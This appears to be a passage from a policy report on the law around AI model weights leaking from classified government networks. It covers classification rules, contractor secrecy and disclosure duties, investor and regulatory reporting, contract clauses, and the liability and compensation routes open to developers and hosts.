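The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classifying national security information. It was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government.

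An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify it. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. It must belong to a listed category, such as military operations, intelligence methods or system vulnerabilities. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security.

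These conditions apply to each fact separately, so only some of the facts about a leak may be classified. The table covers a hypothetical case in which someone copied an ordinary commercial model from an agency's Secret network.

| Fact | Can the government classify it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Probably not | The developer owns them and made them for general sale |
| Where the thief copied them | Usually | The location could reveal which installation runs the model |
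| How the thief copied them | Often | The method could expose a weakness in a government system |
| That a theft happened | It depends how the developer found out | The government controls what it tells the developer, but not what the developer discovers alone |

An agency could argue that it controls the copy of the weights on its own server, since the order's definitions don't include "control". But classification applies to information rather than to a particular file, and the same weights also sit on commercial servers that the agency doesn't control. Earlier rules more explicitly barred the government from classifying a private research product before it acquired a proprietary interest in it, unless the product revealed classified information that its maker had received.

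NASA's *Proprietary information* takes a similar approach. If NASA rejects a company's proposal but thinks it would warrant classification if the government had jurisdiction over it, NASA explains its concerns to the company. The argument for classifying Claude Gov would be stronger, because Anthropic made it for national security customers and so arguably produced it "for" the government.

The method of theft can also be partly classified. The flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit has been public since July 2025, so classifying it would achieve nothing. But the fact that a particular Secret network was still unpatched could be classified, because it would reveal a vulnerability in a government system.

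Suppose the developer finds its model running on an unfamiliar website on December 14, 2026, and a hidden mark in the weights identifies the Secret site that received that copy. Under the order, a contractor that produces information it believes needs classification must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The developer could announce at once that someone had its model, but it might have to wait until January 13 to learn whether it could name the site.

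If a newspaper named the site, the developer's cleared staff still couldn't confirm it, because unauthorized disclosure doesn't automatically declassify anything.

The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare a person, organization or agency embarrassment. "Organization" seems broad enough to cover a cloud host that lost a drive. But the rule depends on the official's purpose, so an official with a genuine security reason can classify a fact even if doing so also hides a mistake.

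Cleared people who know the information can challenge its classification and appeal to an interagency panel. This is unlikely to help during an incident, since ISOO reports that the panel has more than 1,200 appeals waiting, over half of them because agencies missed their deadlines. An uncleared executive can't challenge the classification, and the order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

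### What binds the company and its staff

Once a fact is classified, the federal rules for cleared contractors apply. These rules cover classified information "disclosed to or developed by contractors" (Department of Defense, 2020), so an engineer's own written analysis of a leak could be classified even if no official ever gave her a classified document. Each cleared employee also signs a personal nondisclosure agreement, which still applies after the employee leaves the company.

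A classified contract comes with a security classification specification, form DD 254, which gives the company guidance on what is classified and who must approve public statements. Where the contract includes a standard defense clause on disclosure, the company also needs the contracting officer's written approval to release unclassified information about the contract to outsiders, unless the information is already public. The company must request approval at least ten business days before release, which is longer than many incident-reporting deadlines.

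These clauses bind a developer that supplies its model through an integrator only if the integrator includes them in its contract with the developer. Employees with access to the most sensitive intelligence must also submit related writing to the government before publishing it, a duty called prepublication review. This would include a research paper about how someone stole the weights.

### Who inside the company may know

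A person needs both a clearance and a "need-to-know" to see classified information. The Obama administration defined need-to-know as a determination made within the executive branch, so the developer can't decide for itself that its head of security qualifies.

The contractor rules require clearances for the senior manager responsible for the facility, the facility security officer and the official in charge of countering insider threats. The company can formally exclude other officers and directors from classified information, so it doesn't have to clear its whole board. An AI company's chief security officer may be one of the people it excludes.

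Suppose a cleared engineer learns that a technician at a Secret site has copied the weights through an unpublished flaw in the inference server. She can tell the facility security officer and perhaps the cleared senior manager. The chief security officer runs the same software on thousands of commercial machines and would want to protect them immediately, but he has no clearance. The board is about to approve delivery of a newer model to the same host, and the senior manager could advise the directors to wait but couldn't tell them why.

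Nationality makes this harder, because the government grants clearances almost exclusively to US citizens and AI companies employ many foreign researchers. Security restrictions can divide a company's staff even when no classified information is involved. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The export control directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid compliance problems.

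A developer should therefore get clearances for its chief security officer, its general counsel and at least one director before it delivers the weights. The agency should agree in advance that these people need to know about a suspected theft. For everyone else, the agency can separate out the classified details. The order directs officials to use a classified addendum whenever practicable if only a small part of a document is classified. The agency could send the chief security officer an unclassified notice saying which version was exposed and which software to isolate, without naming the site.

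### Reports to investors and regulators

SEC rules let a listed company delay its public filing about an incident if the attorney general determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and notifies the SEC in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a third can add up to 60 days if the risk is to national security, bringing the total to 120. A separate SEC rule keeps classified information out of filings.

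A company could therefore tell investors that it had lost a valuable model and describe the financial effect without naming the network. Neither rule lets it mislead investors. If executives who knew of a theft claimed that the company's models were secure, investors might sue for fraud. A private company selling shares faces the same risk, even though it doesn't have to file a Form 8-K.

State law can't force a company to reveal information that federal law requires it to keep secret, because federal law prevails. California's SB 53 also appears not to apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The developer might still have to report the unclassified part of the theft, if the theft had caused the kind of harm that makes it reportable. The same reasoning should apply in New York and Illinois. It doesn't extend to a developer's duties under the EU's code of practice,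 because American law has no priority over European law. A developer would probably report only what it had learned outside the classified network and hope that the AI Office accepted this.

Many reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, but the only employees who know about it may be forbidden to tell anyone who handles those reports. American law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs, but it generally makes an exception for an employee who owes someone else a duty not to tell the company. That exception might cover a cleared engineer, in which case her discovery wouldn't start the deadline. But a developer shouldn't rely on it without legal advice, especially if a cleared senior manager also knew.

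### Weights trained on classified data

So far the weights have been commercial property hosted on a classified network. That would change if the military trained a model on its classified data. In March 2026, the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies do this, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarized a report by MIT Technology Review. A copy of a model would train on the data in an accredited data center. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearances. The Pentagon planned to start with tests on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

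Training changes a model's weights, unlike everyday use, and the model can memorize parts of its training data. Someone who stole the trained model might be able to extract a sentence from an intelligence report, or a pattern the model had learned from thousands of reports.

The legal route to classifying these weights is derivative classification, which covers new material made from existing secrets. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, contractors perform derivative classification when they "incorporate, paraphrase, restate, or generate in new form" classified information. They must then mark the new material to match its sources. Whether training always generates the data "in new form" is debatable, since a model may retain little of any one document. But nobody can reliably prove that a large model has memorized nothing, so the safest course is to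 give the weights the highest classification of anything in the training data.

The Obama administration's classification order fits written reports better than models. Someone who classifies a document using several sources must list them, and the list for a model might include millions of files. The classification can normally last up to 25 years, far longer than anyone is likely to use the model. If Los Alamos trained a model on nuclear weapons data, the order wouldn't govern the result, because the Atomic Energy Act has its own rules for such information.

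Classifying the weights would give the developer stronger protection but less freedom. The host would have a clear duty to tell the government if the weights were lost. But a developer without cleared staff couldn't inspect its own model after a theft, or take it back at the end of the contract. Because additional training usually changes the weights only slightly, a thief would get most of the original commercial model. The developer might be unable to tell investors that the classified file contained its main product.

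Training a separate add-on instead of altering the whole model would reduce this problem. The add-on could hold what the model had learned from the classified data and might be only a small fraction of the model's size. The original weights would stay unclassified until the host combined the two. The contract should also state who owns the trained weights, because the department's ownership of the data doesn't determine this.

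### The undisclosed measures of 2026

The government and the largest AI companies already share some safety rules that outsiders can't read. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models before release. A classified threshold determines which models it covers, and RUSI points out that outsiders can't see the criteria. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP report in The Standard, says the order called for developers to submit models 30 days before release. The article also describes an August White House meeting that reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. The review would apply only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

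*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House had finished the review framework by its August 1 deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents or who had seen it. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups called for the framework to be published. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that big companies received.

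A freedom-of-information lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy has revealed little more, yielding 132 pages that were nearly all blacked out, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group.

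The public details of the framework concern testing models before release. It may also include rules on stolen weights or on what companies can disclose, but there is no public evidence of this. If it has such rules, a smaller host that wasn't part of the discussions could be storing a model without knowing what the developer had agreed to.

The government can also ask for discretion without classifying anything. In December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on breaking encryption and confine later work to a small team (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed the report. A developer that receives a similar request after a leak should ask whether it is an order, and under what authority, because a request alone wouldn't excuse missing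 a legal deadline.

The companies that signed the White House accord in September made promises that could conflict with this secrecy. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and aim to have independent board committees meet by January 31, 2027, to review their compliance. If a classified incident involved a failure of the controls under review, a committee without security clearances could approve the company's record without learning of the incident.

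### Secrecy during an investigation, and warning others

There are good reasons to keep a theft secret at first. An announcement could prompt the thief to destroy evidence or leave the country. It could also reveal what the site's monitoring can detect, or draw attention to a flaw that other sites haven't fixed. If the thief were trying to sell the file, official confirmation would prove to buyers that it was genuine.

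Other organizations that hold the same weights need to know about a theft. They may run the same inference server, employ the same maintenance contractor or use the same kind of key manager, so the thief could try the same method on them. They may also have evidence of an earlier attempt in logs that they will soon delete. Agencies using the model need to know too, since an enemy could study the stolen copy for weaknesses.

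The government's handling of the encryption discoveries shows that officials can warn of a problem without disclosing its details. On December 2, US cybersecurity agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption systems in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption methods and identified older ones to remove. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* (Hindustan Times) reported that a US official declined to name the companies. In *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (WPXI), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had been briefed but couldn't yet share all the details.

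A warning about stolen weights could go to far fewer people than the encryption warning, which had to reach operators across the internet, because only a few hosts and agencies may hold a particular version of a frontier model. The agency could tell cleared security contacts at those organizations to preserve their logs, check for unexplained reads of the weight file and isolate a particular program, without having to name the site or the suspect.

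The strongest reason to delay even this limited warning is that the thief might work for one of the organizations receiving it, for instance as a contractor who services several sites. Investigators could then leave that organization out of the warning or wait briefly while they secure the evidence. They should have to justify the delay again every day or two, because each day gives the thief another chance to use the same method elsewhere.

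## Who pays: contracts and liability

If weights leak from a government network, the developer will want compensation as well as information. What it can recover depends mostly on what the agency and the host promised in writing, and partly on whether the law lets it sue the government.

### The released defense contracts

In 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, according to CDAO (2025). The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork, many heavily redacted, through a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

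All four agreements have an information-sharing provision that lets the companies receive test datasets and briefings on military missions, threats and plans for AI. In return, the companies brief the department, in classified and unclassified settings, on how their models perform and what future models may do. These briefings would be a natural place to discuss who might try to steal a model, but the published excerpts don't give a developer any right to see access logs or be told of a leak.

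The Intercept doesn't report any clause on who guards the weights, who owns them, or who pays if they leak, though the redacted text could include such clauses. The government blacked out the descriptions of work added to the agreements after 2025, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27 amendment. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network documents, which could contain one.

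The government disputes that the released document on OpenAI's classified deployment is the final version, so even the readable text may not be what the parties signed.

GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* reported that the department set aside only $1.9 million of the $200 million when it made OpenAI's award. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists a potential value of $1,999,999 and an end date extended to June 2027. Later orders may be recorded elsewhere, but a liability cap based on payments under this record would be less than $2 million.

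OpenAI's award is an "other transaction agreement", a type of contract that Congress exempted from most procurement rules. The parties can negotiate ownership, security and liability almost from scratch. But the standard defense clauses, including the one on cloud incidents, apply only if the parties write them in.

The released papers may not include the contracts that mattered most for Claude. thezvi, who hadn't seen the contract, wrote in March that Anthropic's 2025 deal was for deployment on classified networks, with access through Palantir as well. The Intercept describes the 2025 deals as prototype work and the classified deployment as a follow-up agreement that Anthropic refused to sign. If The Intercept is right, the duties to protect Claude Gov were probably in Anthropic's unreleased agreements with Palantir and other partners.

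### GSA's clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA) has written the first standard federal contract clause specifically for large language models. The clause applies to purchases through GSA and doesn't automatically govern a Defense Department contract for a Secret network. GSA issued the final version on September 28, 2026, as a "class deviation", which lets contracting officers use the clause before GSA completes a formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19.

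GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the draft released in March, would have left ownership of "the underlying AI System and base models" with the companies. It mentioned model weights once, to clarify that a ban on refusing government requests didn't require anyone to alter them. Its duties to restrict access, keep records and monitor for intruders all protected government data.

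The draft also gave the government ownership of any model fine-tuned for it, and required the company to delete its copies when the contract ended and certify the deletion in writing. It did not require an agency to do the same with the company's model.

GSA softened the clause twice after industry complaints. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explains that the June revision replaced a license for "any lawful Government purpose" with one limited to the work in the contract. It also let contractors withhold trade secrets from the documents they must give the government, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

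The final clause is better for a developer on ownership but worse on incident reporting. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the clause lists models among the existing materials that the government doesn't acquire. But a contractor now has to report only incidents that may affect government data. The March draft used FISMA's much broader definition, which would have covered a theft of weights alone.

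The prime contractor, which signs with GSA, carries the main duties even if it doesn't control the model, as Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out. It must pass these duties on to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or running the AI. That would normally include a host that stores an agency's prompts, but might not include a developer that hands over its weights and never sees a prompt.

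Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes Nvidia's Bruce Andrews as arguing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This rule is sensible for protecting an agency's documents, but it does not cover anyone's duty to protect the weights.

The clause's liability cap limits what the contractor owes the government for removing the system if an agency terminates an order for cause. The contractor's share of the removal cost can't exceed 25% of the order's value, or $1 million on a $4 million order. The published accounts describe no corresponding payment from the agency to a developer whose model the agency lost.

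A developer can still ask for one, but the clause overrides a company's commercial terms where they conflict. A separate promise by the agency to guard the weights probably wouldn't conflict, because the clause doesn't cover that. Negotiating the promise into the order would be safer than leaving it in the developer's standard terms.

Developers may also hesitate to push for compensation. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in Anthropic's appeal, argued that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a supply chain risk finding, and warned that technology companies would reconsider whether government work was worth the risk. Now that the D.C. Circuit has upheld the finding, a cautious company might be reluctant even to ask for compensation.

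### The defense act's security framework

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 comes closer to imposing a duty to protect weights. Section 1513 directs the defense department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. Covered technology includes a model's numerical parameters, and the framework has to address insider threats and the theft of AI systems. It is also supposed to set stricter requirements for the most capable systems, which are the most likely targets.

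The framework is meant for companies that develop, deploy or store this technology under defense contracts, so it could bind both developer and host, but only after the department puts it into the procurement rules or a particular contract. If an agency runs the model in its own building, the agency's duties would have to come from another source, such as the department-wide AI security policy that Section 1512 requires.

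Congress asked for a status report on the framework by June 16, 2026. Neither the report nor a finished framework appears to be public. The framework's stated purpose is to reduce risks to the department, so the final text may not give developers a right to compensation. A mandatory standard would still help a developer in a lawsuit, because the developer could point to a specific measure the host had failed to take.

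The 2027 National Defense Authorization Act was unfinished in November. The House had passed its version, and the Senate's had come out of committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Senate bill then stalled in July, when a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 (Mondaq, *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*).

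Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* describes negotiators working on a compromise between the two versions of the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) identifies tighter control of chip exports as the AI issue in the talks. Neither account mentions custody of weights, although reporters could have overlooked a provision in a bill this long.

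### Suing the government for breach of contract

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States for money unless Congress has allowed it. Congress allowed contract suits in the Tucker Act, which sends most large claims to the Court of Federal Claims.

The developer would first need a contract with the government. If it had supplied its model through Palantir, it usually couldn't sue the agency and would have to persuade Palantir to bring the claim on its behalf. The developer would then have to show that the government breached the contract. A license that limits copying to two named sites is easy to enforce if a third copy turns up. If the contract has only a general confidentiality clause, the government could argue that it took reasonable care and a skilled spy got in anyway.

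Proving the size of the loss would be harder still. Courts award damages for losses that the parties could foresee and the owner can prove with reasonable certainty. They have often refused to make the government pay for harm to a contractor's other business. Most of a developer's loss would be harm of that kind, such as losing commercial customers because a rival is selling a copy of the model.

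Secrecy could end the case before a court reached any of this. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that if state secrets prevent a court from deciding a contract claim and a valid defense to it, the court should leave the parties where they were. After a leak from a classified network, the evidence of fault may be secret, and the developer, which bears the loss, would then recover nothing.

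### Trade secrets and takings

Weights that a company keeps private are probably trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets an owner sue someone who steals or knowingly misuses a secret, but it doesn't waive the government's immunity. Another law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization, but companies can't sue under it.

The Federal Tort Claims Act offers a narrower route, allowing some lawsuits over wrongs by government employees. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit let a drug company pursue such a claim after the Food and Drug Administration put the company's trade secrets on a public website. A developer could cite that case if an agency employee posted its weights online. It would have more trouble suing over an employee's policy judgment about how much security to buy, because the act protects discretionary decisions. The act also excludes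 wrongs by independent contractors, which would normally include a cloud host.

The Fifth Amendment provides another argument, because it requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret test data to get its pesticides approved. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so the government's use or disclosure of data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted before or after, because it had no such guarantee to rely on.

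Developers therefore have reason to get an explicit written promise of confidentiality before handing over the weights. Even with that promise, a takings claim may not cover theft, because *Monsanto* concerned deliberate use and disclosure under a statute. If a foreign spy copies the weights from a badly guarded server, the government hasn't taken them for its own purposes. Courts generally treat accidental harm as a tort rather than a taking unless it was the direct and probable result of an authorized government action. They also tend to require a company with a contract to pursue contract claims instead of a takings claim.

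A takings claim would be stronger if an agency deliberately gave the weights to another contractor to study. But that would be misuse by the customer, not the kind of leak most security measures are meant to prevent.

### What the Navy paid for extra copies

The developer might be able to recover money under copyright law if the agency itself made unauthorized copies of the weights. Congress allows copyright claims against the government in the Court of Federal Claims, for "reasonable and entire compensation". The developer would first have to show that copyright covers weights, which is uncertain because training software, rather than a person, sets their values.

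*Bitmanagement v. United States* shows how little such a claim can be worth. Bitmanagement, a German company, sold the Navy licenses for software that displays three-dimensional scenes. The Navy then installed the program on more than 400,000 computers, far more than its licenses covered. In 2021 the Federal Circuit held that the company had implicitly agreed to this, but only if the Navy used a program to track and limit the number of simultaneous users. The Navy hadn't done so for most of the copies, so those copies infringed Bitmanagement's copyright.

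Bitmanagement originally sued for almost $600 million. The Court of Federal Claims awarded it $154,400, less than 40 cents per installed copy, and the Federal Circuit upheld the award in 2025. The trial court estimated what the two sides would have agreed to before the copying began, and based the price on how many people were likely to use the program.

Suppose a developer licenses a model to an agency for two sites at $5 million per site each year, and the agency runs it at a third site for a year without telling the developer. The agency might owe about $5 million, the fee for one more site. If a thief copied the weights from that third site, the developer would lose far more, but the copyright award would still cover only the agency's extra use. A developer that wants to recover more should therefore set a price for unauthorized copies in the license, which a court might enforce as the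 parties' own estimate of the damage.

### Why an agency can't promise to cover everything

Agency officials usually can't promise that the government will pay whatever a leak costs. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids federal employees to commit the government to spending money that Congress hasn't appropriated, and an open-ended promise could exceed any appropriation. Standard procurement clauses also make such promises unenforceable when they appear in a supplier's terms.

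The act doesn't prevent a developer from winning an ordinary breach of contract case, because Congress has created a standing fund to pay court judgments. An agency can also promise a fixed sum if it has the money available when it signs. It could lawfully promise $20 million for a proven leak on those terms, but few program managers would want to hold that much unspent in case of a theft.

Public Law 85-804, a 1958 law, lets the government give defense contractors broader protection for unusually hazardous work. The standard clause under that law can cover damage to the contractor's own property, but it excludes lost profits. A developer that lost exclusive use of its model would mostly lose future profits, so this protection might not help much even if officials agreed to grant it.

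### Liability caps and indemnities in host contracts

A host doesn't have sovereign immunity, but its contracts usually limit what it pays. AWS's standard customer agreement, for example, has long capped liability at what the customer paid for the affected service over the previous 12 months. It also excludes lost profits. A large developer can negotiate better terms, often a higher cap for security breaches. Courts may also refuse to apply a cap to deliberate wrongdoing.

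Hosts have a reasonable argument for these liability limits. A company that charges a few million dollars to run servers can't insure against every loss its customers might suffer, and without a cap it would have to charge them all much more.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually from claims by outsiders. A host might agree to pay if a stolen model leaked personal data and the people affected sued the developer. That promise wouldn't cover the value of the model unless the contract also listed the developer's own losses.

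In this hypothetical example, the model cost $500 million to train, the host charges $12 million a year, and the host's carelessness allows a thief to copy the weights.

| What the contract provides | Most the host would pay | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| No contract between developer and host | Possibly nothing | 0% |
| Cap of 12 months' fees | $12 million | 2.4% |
| Cap of three times those fees | $36 million | 7.2% |
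| Fixed payment of $100 million for a proven leak | $100 million | 20% |

Training cost is only a rough measure of the loss. An old model may be worth much less than it cost, while a leading one could be worth several times as much. The developer also keeps its own copy and can go on selling it.

If the developer has no contract with the host, it might sue for negligence. Many states don't allow such claims for purely financial losses, and the host could argue that it only followed the agency's instructions. A trade-secret claim against the host would usually fail because the host didn't steal or knowingly misuse the weights. The thief would be liable, but is unlikely to pay if it is a foreign intelligence service.

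The cap also reduces the host's financial incentive to buy security. Suppose an extra $2 million a year of monitoring would cut the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 1%. On average, that would prevent $5 million of loss a year, so the monitoring is worth buying. But with a $12 million cap, the host's expected payments would fall by only $120,000 a year. The host might still buy the monitoring to protect its accreditation or reputation. If it would not, the developer would do better to pay for the monitoring and require it in the contract than to negotiate a higher cap.
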